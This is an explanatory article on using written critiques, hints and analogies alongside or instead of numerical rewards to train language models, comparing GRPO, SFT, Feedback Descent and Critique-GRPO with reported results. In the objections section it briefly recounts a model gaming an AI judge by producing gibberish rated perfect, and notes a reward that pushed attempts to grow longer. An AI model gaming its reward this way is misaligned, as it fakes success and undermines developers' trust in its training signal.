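# Natural-language feedback, hints and analogies as training signals for language models

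## How language models learn from scores, and what partial credit means

Natural-language feedback consists of written critiques, hints, explanations or analogies that developers use to train a language model, either alongside a numerical score or in place of one. Much of today's training for reasoning uses only the score. The model attempts a problem, an automatic checker marks the answer right or wrong, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more probable. The main reason to add written feedback is that a mark of right or wrong gives very little information about an attempt. Training on these marks alone still works better than one might guess, and written feedback is worth the extra effort only if it improves on that.

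A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, their term for any rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of general text. Everything below concerns the later stage, post-training, which fits the model to particular kinds of work.

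### Imitation, and trial and error

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. The developer collects problems with good answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. In the standard formula, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, the quantity to minimise for each example is

loss = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)]

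where P is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer, after reading the problem and the tokens before it. Where P is already near 1, the term is close to zero. Where P is small, the term is large and so is the adjustment. Every token supplies a correction, so SFT gets a lot out of each example. The catch is that somebody has to have the answer, and the model practises on another author's text instead of on its own mistakes.

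In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and each complete attempt, called a rollout, receives a single number as a scalar reward. This requires a way to recognise a good solution, but nobody has to supply one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise when it trained its models on mathematics and code, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*.

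A reward of 1 means more on a hard problem than on an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, handles this by comparison. The model attempts the same problem several times, often 8 or 16, and each rollout gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

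The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. The training program raises the probability of every token in a rollout when the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap on each change and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the steps small. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so if a failed attempt contains nine good lines and one bad one, training makes all ten less likely.

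Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 1 is correct. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, about −0.38. Some software divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35. Either way, all seven wrong attempts get the same number, whether the model made a mistake only in the last line or wrote nonsense throughout.

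If all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all 8 are right.

This is common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all 8 attempts in a group get the same result with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, or about 66% for a problem the model solves one time in twenty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of 8, 44% of the problems would yield no signal, and at a group size of 64, 17% still would not. Some of this loss is harmless, since the model has little to learn from problems it always solves, but it failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4% of the problems.

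*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups of attempts that all receive the same score and samples other problems until the batch is full. This saves computation, but the model learns nothing from the discarded problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with practically no successful attempts the "dead zone". On the paper's hard test problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts only about 35% of the time. Giving the model a hint can help some attempts at such problems succeed.

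Dividing by the standard deviation gives rarer successes larger advantages. At the edge of this zone, one success in 64 attempts would get about +7.9, even if it was a lucky guess.

### Partial credit in numbers

Partial credit is any training signal that separates a nearly successful attempt from a hopeless one. Take the equation 3(x − 2) = 12 and this attempt at it:

3x − 2 = 12, so 3x = 14, so x = 14/3.

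The right answer is x = 6. A right-or-wrong checker returns 0, as it would for a blank page.

One remedy is to count the tests that an attempt passes. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do long jobs in a Linux terminal, such as finding a fault in a program, repairing it and proving that the repair works. Complete successes on many of these tasks were too rare to learn from. Each task had its own automatic checks, so the team set the reward to the number of checks passed divided by 20. Passing half the checks earns 0.5 on a hard task with 20 checks, but 0.1 on an easy task with 4. The team wanted this difference because the task designers had given harder tasks more checks, each meant to stand for a roughly similar amount of work.

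On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 held-out terminal tasks, an early run with right-or-wrong rewards raised the untuned model's score from 43.8% to 47.2%. SFT had reached 49.4%, and the run that counted passed checks started from that fine-tuned model and reached 64.0%. Partial credit can't be given credit for the whole difference, because the two runs also used different tasks, starting models and stabilising methods, and Yang and colleagues say they have no matched comparison. GRPO with the same check-counting reward scored only 51.7% at both points where the team measured it. The successful run used PPO, an older method in which a second network, called a critic, learns to predict the final reward and so replaces GRPO's group average.

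The model still receives the check count as one number at the end of a rollout that may contain hundreds of commands. Two attempts that fail completely different checks can earn the same reward, and the number doesn't show which command caused a failure. This kind of reward can also distort behaviour. In experiments with a smaller model, rewarding more passing checks led to longer and longer attempts.

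Scoring each reasoning step shows where an attempt goes wrong. A scorer that checks whether each line follows from the one before would mark the algebra attempt 0, 1, 1, because the bracket is expanded incorrectly but the next two steps are sound. The 0 doesn't show what is wrong with the expansion or what a correct one would look like, and if the scorer misjudges a step, training will push the model in the wrong direction.

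A rubric is a list of criteria, and a rubric score is the number (or weighted sum) of criteria that an attempt meets. For the algebra attempt, the criteria might be "expands the bracket correctly", "isolates x" and "checks the answer by substitution", for a score of 1 out of 3. The grader has to work out which criteria the attempt failed, but the total doesn't show which ones they were. *TRCA* (2026) uses rubrics to assign credit to individual steps in long agent tasks. When every rollout in a group fails, the final outcomes give no way to rank them, so step-level credit becomes the main way to distinguish the failures, though like any numerical score it doesn't describe how to fix them.

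### Partial credit in words

Here are four kinds of text that a teacher might write about the same algebra attempt.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Text about a particular attempt that identifies what is wrong or right in it, and may include the repair | "Your first step multiplies x by 3 but leaves the 2 alone. It should read 3x − 6 = 12. The later steps are fine." |
| Hint | Text that helps with a problem without giving the full solution | "Try dividing both sides by 3 before doing anything else." |
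| Explanation | Text that gives the reason why an answer or action is right or wrong | "14/3 is wrong because 3(x − 2) means three copies of x − 2, and three copies take away three 2s, not one." |
| Analogy | A comparison that carries a structure of relations from a familiar case (the source) to a new one (the target) | "Three friends each buy a ticket at x pounds with a £2 voucher. Together they save £6. The 3 is the friends, and every friend has a voucher." |

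The differences between these types of feedback matter for training, even though the types overlap in practice and a critique often contains an explanation. The critique makes sense only next to this attempt, and it does much of the correcting for the learner. The hint could have been written before anyone tried the problem. The explanation applies to every bracket with a number in front of it. The analogy contains hardly any algebra, and it helps only if the learner matches friends to the 3 and vouchers to the 2.

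Most methods that use natural-language feedback, hints or analogies show them to the model only during training. Information available only during training is called privileged information. A model that solves 3(x − 2) = 12 with a hint may not be able to solve it later without one, and solving it either way doesn't guarantee that the model can solve a different kind of problem.

### What counts as a different kind

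Out-of-distribution (OOD) is the usual label for test problems that differ from the training examples, and people apply it to very different things.

The easiest test of transfer uses new problems of the same kind. For example, a model trained on 3(x − 2) = 12 is tested on 5(y − 4) = 10. Yang and colleagues train and test on terminal jobs run through the same software, although they call the training tasks fully out-of-distribution because those tasks share nothing with the benchmark. This setup guards reasonably well against memorised answers but is a modest test of transfer.

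Harder problems stay within the same subject, such as 2(3(x − 1) + 4) = 20 in algebra. New subjects might be chemistry or contract law, where only general habits such as checking one's work could carry over from algebra.

In the remaining case, the training examples fit more than one rule. If every training problem contained the expression 3(x − 2), the rules "multiply everything in the bracket by the number outside" and "write 3x − 6" would earn identical scores, however long the model trained on those problems. The two rules would give different answers only on a new kind of problem, such as one with a 5 in front of the bracket. Whether the model solves that problem depends on which rule it learned, and getting better at the training problems doesn't determine which one that is.

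A change of format can look like any of these failures. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) tested small models on calling software tools. On simple one-step tasks, fine-tuned models' scores dropped sharply when both the tools and the required format were new, but not when only the tools were new. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored lower than the untrained model on a wider set of tasks after SFT on one task, but higher after RL. Much of the drop came from gibberish that received a zero under strict scoring.

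### How far ordinary training already generalises

The best-known finding in this area comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) could handle rules that changed after training. In one task, a card game, the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0% in the text version of the game, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. The other task was street navigation, which used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. RL raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

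Those gaps are surprisingly large, but RL had two advantages. It started from a model that SFT had already taught the output format. It also used more than a score, because the checker returned both a reward and some text after each answer, and the next prompt included that text. The experiment is therefore an imperfect baseline for training on numbers alone.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and traced it to training prompts that all stated the same rule in the same words. A model could fit those examples either by following the prompt or by ignoring that part of it. To find out which the models had learned, the team built fake environments for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the prompt asked for moves as numbers but the scorer accepted only the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Fine-tuned models did about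 as well there as on the original task, which showed that they were ignoring the instruction.

Varying the stated rule from one training example to the next was a simple fix. SFT then coped well with unseen rules, and success in the fake environments collapsed, as it should. For harder problems, such as bigger grids and extra boxes, SFT needed demonstrations with the reasoning written out. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these two games. However, the written reasoning came from a model that had already gone through RL on the same tasks, so this is imitation of RL's results more than a replacement for RL.

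Hou and colleagues found a different imbalance, which is that RL typically generates eight rollouts per problem while SFT sees one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on general reasoning outside mathematics, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one answer per problem scored lower than RL. SFT with as many rollouts as RL, about 138,000, matched it, and a blend with 90% of its data from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better still. About 98,000 of the 138,000 rollouts had wrong final answers, yet including them helped. The team guesses that wrong attempts contain correct steps, which is a small argument for partial credit.

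Some reported failures to generalize come from stopping training too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on long worked solutions in mathematics. After one pass through the data, its results on other subjects were mixed. On several benchmarks, performance fell and then recovered. After eight passes, the model's score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding. Weaker models gained little and mostly copied the length of the solutions. Resistance to harmful requests also got worse.

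Whether SFT or RL does better also depends on the task. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) compared the best checkpoint of each method on multilingual tool use, and on one test split SFT got 67.4% of function calls right, against 55.3% for GRPO. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), RL after SFT helped most on out-of-domain problems. A method that trains on written feedback should therefore beat both RL and SFT with varied prompts, plenty of rollouts and enough passes through the data, since beating SFT trained on a single prompt template is weak evidence.

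Gains from RL training still transfer poorly to new subjects. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 publicly available RL-trained models with the models they started from. Accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects they were trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Because the 18 models differed in many ways, the team also trained three small models under identical settings. Training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine.

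That result seems to conflict with the ten-point gain that Hou and colleagues measured. One possible reason is that the starting models differed. Hou and colleagues started with a raw model that scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 45.7 after RL on mathematics. A jump of that size probably includes learning to finish an answer in a form the grader accepts. Of the 18 models that Hu and colleagues compared, 15 started from models that had already had some post-training. But the starting point can't fully explain the difference, because one of the three that began raw, a coding model, lost about 23 points outside its training subject.

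The choice of model can even reverse the result. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. SFT did more widespread damage, especially to Gemma, whose demonstrations came from a Qwen model. The researchers attribute this to RL strengthening any strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. Even if that explanation is wrong, when written feedback or any other method improves one model family on new subjects, it may not do the same for another.

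## The case for adding words to the score

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues put forward an early version of the proposal, called imitation learning from language feedback. A person criticises a model's answer, a model rewrites the answer to address the criticism, and fine-tuning makes the rewritten answer more probable. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count several hundred papers on verbal feedback and self-correction, up from a handful in early 2020.

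One reason to add words is that a score alone doesn't explain why it was given. Suppose a model controlling a game character runs to the right, reaches the goal and receives a reward. "Run right" and "reach the goal" both fit the reward, just as two rules fitted every problem containing 3(x − 2). A trainer can remove the ambiguity by writing "go to the goal, wherever it is", if the model interprets the sentence correctly and training changes the model accordingly.

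In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that reinforcement learning is like "sucking supervision through a straw". When a model solves a mathematics problem, he said, training on the score also reinforces any wrong turns it took before it recovered. A person would review the work and decide which parts went well. But Karpathy hadn't yet seen anyone show convincingly that models can learn from this kind of review. He also considered reinforcement learning much better than imitation, the main method before it.

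Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* illustrates the same problem with a cake. The judge likes the ganache and wants far more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". The baker may have to bake many more cakes to discover that the judge wants more cherries, which the judge knew after one bite.

### What a written comment can add

The failed attempt at 3(x − 2) = 12 began with 3x − 2 = 12. A teacher could point out where the error is (the first line), what caused it (multiplying only the x), how to fix it (write 3x − 6) and which general lesson applies (the number outside a bracket multiplies everything inside it).

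Evidence that one of these kinds of feedback helps isn't evidence that the others do, though people often group them as "richer feedback". The location and the fix help with the current attempt, but a model could use both without getting any better at another equation, such as 5(y − 4) = 10. The cause helps more widely if the model tends to make the same mistake, though a teacher who sees only the finished attempt has to infer the cause and may get it wrong. The general lesson is the most likely to help with new kinds of problem, but it is easy to state too broadly or too narrowly.

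Of the four, step-by-step scores can supply only the location.

### How much information a score carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a pass/fail score carries on average

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result yields 1 bit of information on average when the probability of success, p, is one half. It yields less for any other p because the result is easier to predict. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, each attempt yields about 0.29 bits, so eight attempts yield at most about 2.3 bits in total. At one success in a thousand, each attempt yields about 0.01 bits.

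The model may write a great deal to receive that fraction of a bit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that ordinary next-token training provides about 3 bits per token for most of its course, while RL provides less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token on attempts of 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth on tasks that take a million tokens. The essay speculates that this makes RL narrow, so that it can greatly improve the skills a model practises but brings fewer improvements elsewhere. If that is right, feedback that carries more information might help models generalise.

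Extra bits don't necessarily help. A string of 100 random letters contains about 470 bits, but memorising it doesn't make a model better at algebra. The Oxford essay makes a similar point about the exact wording of hasty internet comments, and it stresses that its figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Storing a reward as a 32-bit number raises the limit to 32 bits, but the model could probably use only a few of them.

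Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a case where RL worked better than SFT, although its signal carries fewer bits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, but let training change only a few numbers. With 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes), RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached 83%. With 120, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%.

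Their explanation is that a demonstration contains many bits but doesn't mark which ones matter for solving the problem. A reward contains very few bits, but all of them concern success. There are other possible explanations. The model may have seen similar problems before, so a tiny change was enough to bring out an ability it already had. SFT also used answers the model hadn't written, and Hou and colleagues found that SFT can match RL when given enough suitable answers.

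Like a demonstration, a critique has a tone, a length and a choice of words, and a model trained on it may absorb those along with the point about the bracket. The argument from information therefore shows that text could help, but not whether a particular text will.

### When words make learning faster

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out conditions under which comments speed up learning. Their learner tries to score well but never sees its score. Instead, it receives a comment after each attempt and drops any hypotheses about its situation that don't fit the comments. In the game Battleship, a hypothesis would be a possible arrangement of the hidden ships.

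For this to work, the set of hypotheses has to include the true one, and the learner has to know how well each action would score under each hypothesis. It also needs a way to check whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis. The comments can be noisy, but on average no false hypothesis can fit them better than the true one.

Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which every attempt could still be informative. An attempt can be informative if two hypotheses fit all the comments so far but predict different scores for it. In their main example, the learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps and S options at each step. The last column below gives the values for L = 5 and S = 10, ignoring constant factors.

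| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S to the power L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

A learner told only whether its answer is right or wrong may have to try every combination of steps. If it is also told where the first error is, it can get the steps right one at a time, which is exponentially faster. Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from scores if the comments reveal every difference between hypotheses that would affect the score. If the comments are random text, they reveal nothing, and the measure of difficulty becomes infinite.

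HELiX, the algorithm from Xu and colleagues, acts on the most optimistic hypothesis that fits the comments, unless all the remaining hypotheses agree on the best action. In theory, its average shortfall from the best possible score shrinks towards zero. A practical version, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes and scores the hypotheses, earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether language models can judge hypotheses as reliably as the theorem requires.

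The table is about finding one hidden solution, so it covers the location and the fix but not the general lesson. Reaching x = 6 in five attempts instead of 100,000 doesn't show that the learner can solve the next equation. The theory allows for transfer when a hypothesis covers many cases. For example, if a hypothesis describes a viewer's taste in films, a comment on one film also tells the learner about others. Transfer then depends on which hypotheses the learner considers, which the theory takes as given.

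### Feedback Descent

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) applies this argument in a loop with two parts. An evaluator compares a new candidate with the best one so far and returns a verdict and a written comment. A language model, acting as editor, reads the best candidate and all the comments so far, then writes a new candidate. If the new candidate wins the comparison, it becomes the best so far. The loop can run for a thousand rounds.

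The main test was drug design. The candidates were molecules written as strings of text, and a docking program estimated how strongly each would bind to a target protein. The score was the binding strength minus a penalty for being unlike a usable drug:

score = binding strength − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness)

Stanford AI Lab's example compares two molecules for a protein that common heart drugs block. Molecule 1 has a binding strength of 6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, for a score of about 5.04. Molecule 2, the heart drug metoprolol, binds more strongly, at 7.1, but its drug-likeness is 0.714 and its score is 4.24. Someone who saw only the scores would keep molecule 1 and discard molecule 2. The detailed report shows that molecule 1 lacks a basic amine, the nitrogen-containing group through which molecule 2 binds to the protein. A chemist would try adding one to molecule 1.

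Across six proteins, the best molecules that Feedback Descent found scored 9.91 on average, compared with 8.90 for REINVENT, an RL method built for molecules. According to Stanford AI Lab, Feedback Descent also needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls on average, which matters when each test is slow or expensive.

The comparisons within the method are more informative. When the editor received only better-or-worse verdicts, the average fell to 8.17, barely above the 8.13 from sampling many molecules with no feedback. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the comments so that they referred to the wrong molecules, the average was 7.81, lower than with no feedback. So the improvement depended on the content of the comments.

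However, the comments were unusually good. They drew on chemical software and databases of known compounds, and the editor also had a description of the target protein. REINVENT had none of this, so the 3.8-fold saving reflects a lot of chemical knowledge as well as the use of words. Individual results also look noisy. On one protein, shuffling half the comments gave a better molecule than shuffling a quarter of them.

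Feedback Descent edits a text artifact, such as a molecule's formula or a prompt, and leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Lee and colleagues used the same loop to improve the prompts of a small Qwen model, and the improved prompts beat GRPO on all four tasks tested, even though GRPO could change the model itself. On a fact-checking task, the improved prompts scored 60.0% and GRPO scored 38.7%. But without the improved prompt, the model performs exactly as it did before. Lee and colleagues also note that their best molecules don't resemble approved drugs. That makes the molecules new, but it doesn't show that the editor would do better on a seventh protein without comments. Feedback Descent is good evidence that comments help while a model can see them, but it doesn't test whether a model has learned to generalise.

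### Objections

A score gives training a fixed objective, whereas somebody or something has to interpret a comment. An exact-match checker applies the same standard to every answer. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider feedback such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" hard to convert into a number. That seems right, but leaving it in words doesn't make it clearer. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to use critiques may learn to obey them even when they are wrong.

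One answer is to test a comment before relying on it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) treats the information a program extracts from a comment as a proposal that later evidence can overturn. On a film recommendation task with at most 20 evaluated attempts, this method succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 42% for the best prompting method tested. It also held up better when the extracted information was wrong, as long as its contradiction detector was reliable.

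Scores aren't always fixed objectives either. In many tasks the score comes from another language model acting as judge. Karpathy told Patel about a model in training that suddenly appeared to have solved all of its mathematics problems. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as perfect. The objection is strongest where a simple, reliable checker exists, and much weaker where the score already depends on a judge's reading of the answer.

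Good critiques also take effort. Stanford AI Lab replies that the evaluator has already done the thinking and only has to write it down, which adds little work when a single attempt takes half an hour to run. This applies to the cake judge, but a program that compares 14/3 with 6 produces no reasoning to write down. Someone would have to pay for a person or a capable model to work out what went wrong in each attempt. Tayal and colleagues report that specially trained critics do better than models that criticise their own work, but training them adds to the cost.

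A deeper worry is that some skills may not depend on words. People often sense that a situation is unfamiliar before they can say why, and the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of experts such as fire commanders suggest that much of this happens without verbal reasoning. Whoever writes a comment has already decided which features matter, so comments on familiar kinds of problem may be of limited use to a model that fails because it doesn't notice a new kind. On this view, text can complement the skill but can't replace it, much as a book about negotiation helps someone who also negotiates. The argument is plausible for people but more speculative for language models, which do much of their work in text and needn't detect novelty the way people do.

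### Replacing the score or supplementing it

Luo and colleagues want to do without scalar rewards. They challenge Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. They point out that an answer judged "redundant but correct" and one judged "compact but full of typos" might both score 0.8, and that a reward of 1 is much easier to get on simple mathematics than on hard programming. They instead train the model on answers paired with critiques, then ask it for an answer that would receive praise. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat GRPO.

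Some form of score remains even when the feedback is in words. Luo and colleagues show that their ideal model is the one that maximises the log-probability of receiving praise, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. That log-probability is a single number for each answer, which nobody has to write down but the model has to learn implicitly from the critiques. Feedback Descent uses comments to suggest changes, but it also uses a plain verdict to decide which ones to keep.

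*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward as the objective and adds text feedback, which carries more information than a one-bit reward and takes less effort to produce than a full demonstration. Keeping the reward seems safer than replacing it with text wherever a trustworthy checker exists, since discarding a reliable signal gains nothing. The case for replacing it is stronger in areas such as writing and advice, where any score would summarize somebody's opinion.

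Adding critiques to RL does little, however, to improve the answers a model gives without them. Song and colleagues let a model attempt a problem, read a critique and try again, and used ordinary RL to reward both attempts. The second attempts improved, but the first attempts hardly did. The objective doesn't require the model to apply what it learns from a critique to later first attempts. Song and colleagues got better first attempts by training the model to give its corrected second answer straight away. This is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to imitate what it does when it has extra information.

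## Learning from corrected answers and from written critiques

To improve a model's first attempts, training has to get something from the critique into the model's weights. Three fairly direct methods do this using a problem, an attempt and a critique. They differ in what the model gets as input and what it is trained to output.

An attempt to solve 3(x − 2) = 12 began with 3x − 2 = 12 and ended with x = 14/3. The critique is "Your first step multiplies x by 3 but leaves the 2 alone. It should read 3x − 6 = 12."

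| Method | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Revise and imitate | The equation | A revision: 3x − 6 = 12, so 3x = 18, so x = 6 |
| Condition on the critique | The equation and the critique | The original attempt, ending in x = 14/3 |
| Learn to write critiques | The equation and the original attempt | The critique |

Teaching a model to write x = 14/3 looks perverse, but the model learns to write it only when the prompt contains that criticism. After training, the prompt contains praise instead. (Self-distillation can use critiques too, to correct a model token by token.)

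### Revising an answer and imitating the revision

Imitation learning from language feedback began with *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), in which the team wrote comments on only 100 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. For each comment, the language model InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions of the summary, and a program picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post, without seeing the comment. In the algebra example, the model would be trained to write 3x − 6 = 12 straight after reading the equation.

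Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 51% result was striking for GPT-3 with 100 comments, though it is now mainly of historical interest.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of revising in general, because the team didn't train a model on revisions written without comments. However, the selected revisions addressed at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions that InstructGPT wrote without seeing the comment.

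Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, named the method and collected 5,000 comments from paid annotators. The earlier way of choosing revisions no longer beat a random choice, so the team asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the comment and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". Evaluators preferred these choices to random ones 56% of the time. Choosing the longest revision did better, at 65%.

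Training on the chosen revisions worked about as well as training on summaries the annotators had written themselves, or better. The best system also used a reward model, trained on ordinary preference data (people's choices between pairs of summaries), to pick the best of 64 outputs from the fine-tuned model. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the annotators' about 50.8% of the time. Both projects tested on unseen posts from the same Reddit collection, which is the easiest kind of transfer.

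At the time, only very large models could revise reliably enough for this. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to delete particular words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version. Models of about 7 billion parameters can now revise mathematical solutions, so a model can revise its own work throughout training.

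### Adding revisions to reinforcement learning

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Critique-GRPO. The model makes several attempts at a problem. If they all fail, the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO, but under Critique-GRPO it reads a critique of each attempt and writes a revision. The method then adds some of the revisions, choosing correct ones first, to the group of original attempts. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, without the usual division by the standard deviation.

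Suppose four attempts at the equation all give the wrong answer, x = 14/3. Under GRPO, every advantage is zero. If one correct revision joins the group, the mean reward is 1/5, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.8 and each failed attempt gets −0.2. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the revision when prompted with the equation alone, without the failed attempt or the critique. The model is therefore trained on both the first attempts and the revision, but not on the critique.

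A model would rarely write such a revision without help, so some of the revision's tokens start with very low probabilities. A weighting called policy shaping gives those tokens more influence. Zhang and colleagues also remove GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model.

To find out what a critique must contain, the team took models already trained with GRPO and collected the training problems that each model failed in all four attempts. These made up 29% of 4,000 problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, 17% for Qwen3-8B-Base and under 4% for Qwen3-8B. The models then revised their failed attempts using one of three kinds of critique. The shortest only labelled the solution incorrect, the second also gave the right final answer, and the longest was a step-by-step evaluation by GPT-4o. The table gives the share of these problems for which at least one revision was right.

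| Critique | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 7.1% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Correctness and the answer | 6.9% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Step-by-step | 55.4% | 67.0% | 20.0% |

The step-by-step critiques did far better than the answer alone, even though GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 50% to 66% of the failed attempts. It's odd that the answer added so little, since a model could have passed by copying it.

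The step-by-step critiques also included help with the solution. In one example, about a sphere inside a cone, GPT-4o reviews the attempt in seven steps, outlines the right method and states the final answer, 7/25. A critique that includes much of the solution can clearly help the model solve problems it had always failed, at least while it can see the critique. It's less clear how much pointing out the error contributed.

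Performance without critiques improved much less. The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Base after training on 4,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics column averages five benchmarks. The other averages three that Zhang and colleagues count as out-of-distribution (OOD): GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro and TheoremQA. TheoremQA tests the use of mathematical theorems, so it isn't very far from the training subject. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO with some of the normalisation removed.

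| Training | Mathematics | OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| GRPO | 40.7 | 41.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 41.3 | 44.9 |
| Critique-GRPO, correctness only | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| Critique-GRPO, correctness and the answer | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step | 47.9 | 45.7 |

The word "incorrect" gives the model no more information than a reward of 0. The version that uses only this word and the step-by-step version both give the model a second attempt and train on it in the same way, so comparing them isolates the value of the longer critique. The longer critique added 3.6 points in mathematics, mostly from five more correct answers on two small competition tests with 70 questions in total. On the OOD tests it added 0.5 points, and the full method beat Dr. GRPO, which uses no critiques, by only 0.8.

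The pattern was similar for Qwen3-8B. On the OOD tests, Dr. GRPO scored 58.0, Critique-GRPO with correctness-only critiques scored 59.3, and Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques scored 59.5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved more, from 31.5 with GRPO to 37.3 with Critique-GRPO. But the team reports neither Dr. GRPO nor correctness-only results for that model, so we can't attribute the gain to the critique's content.

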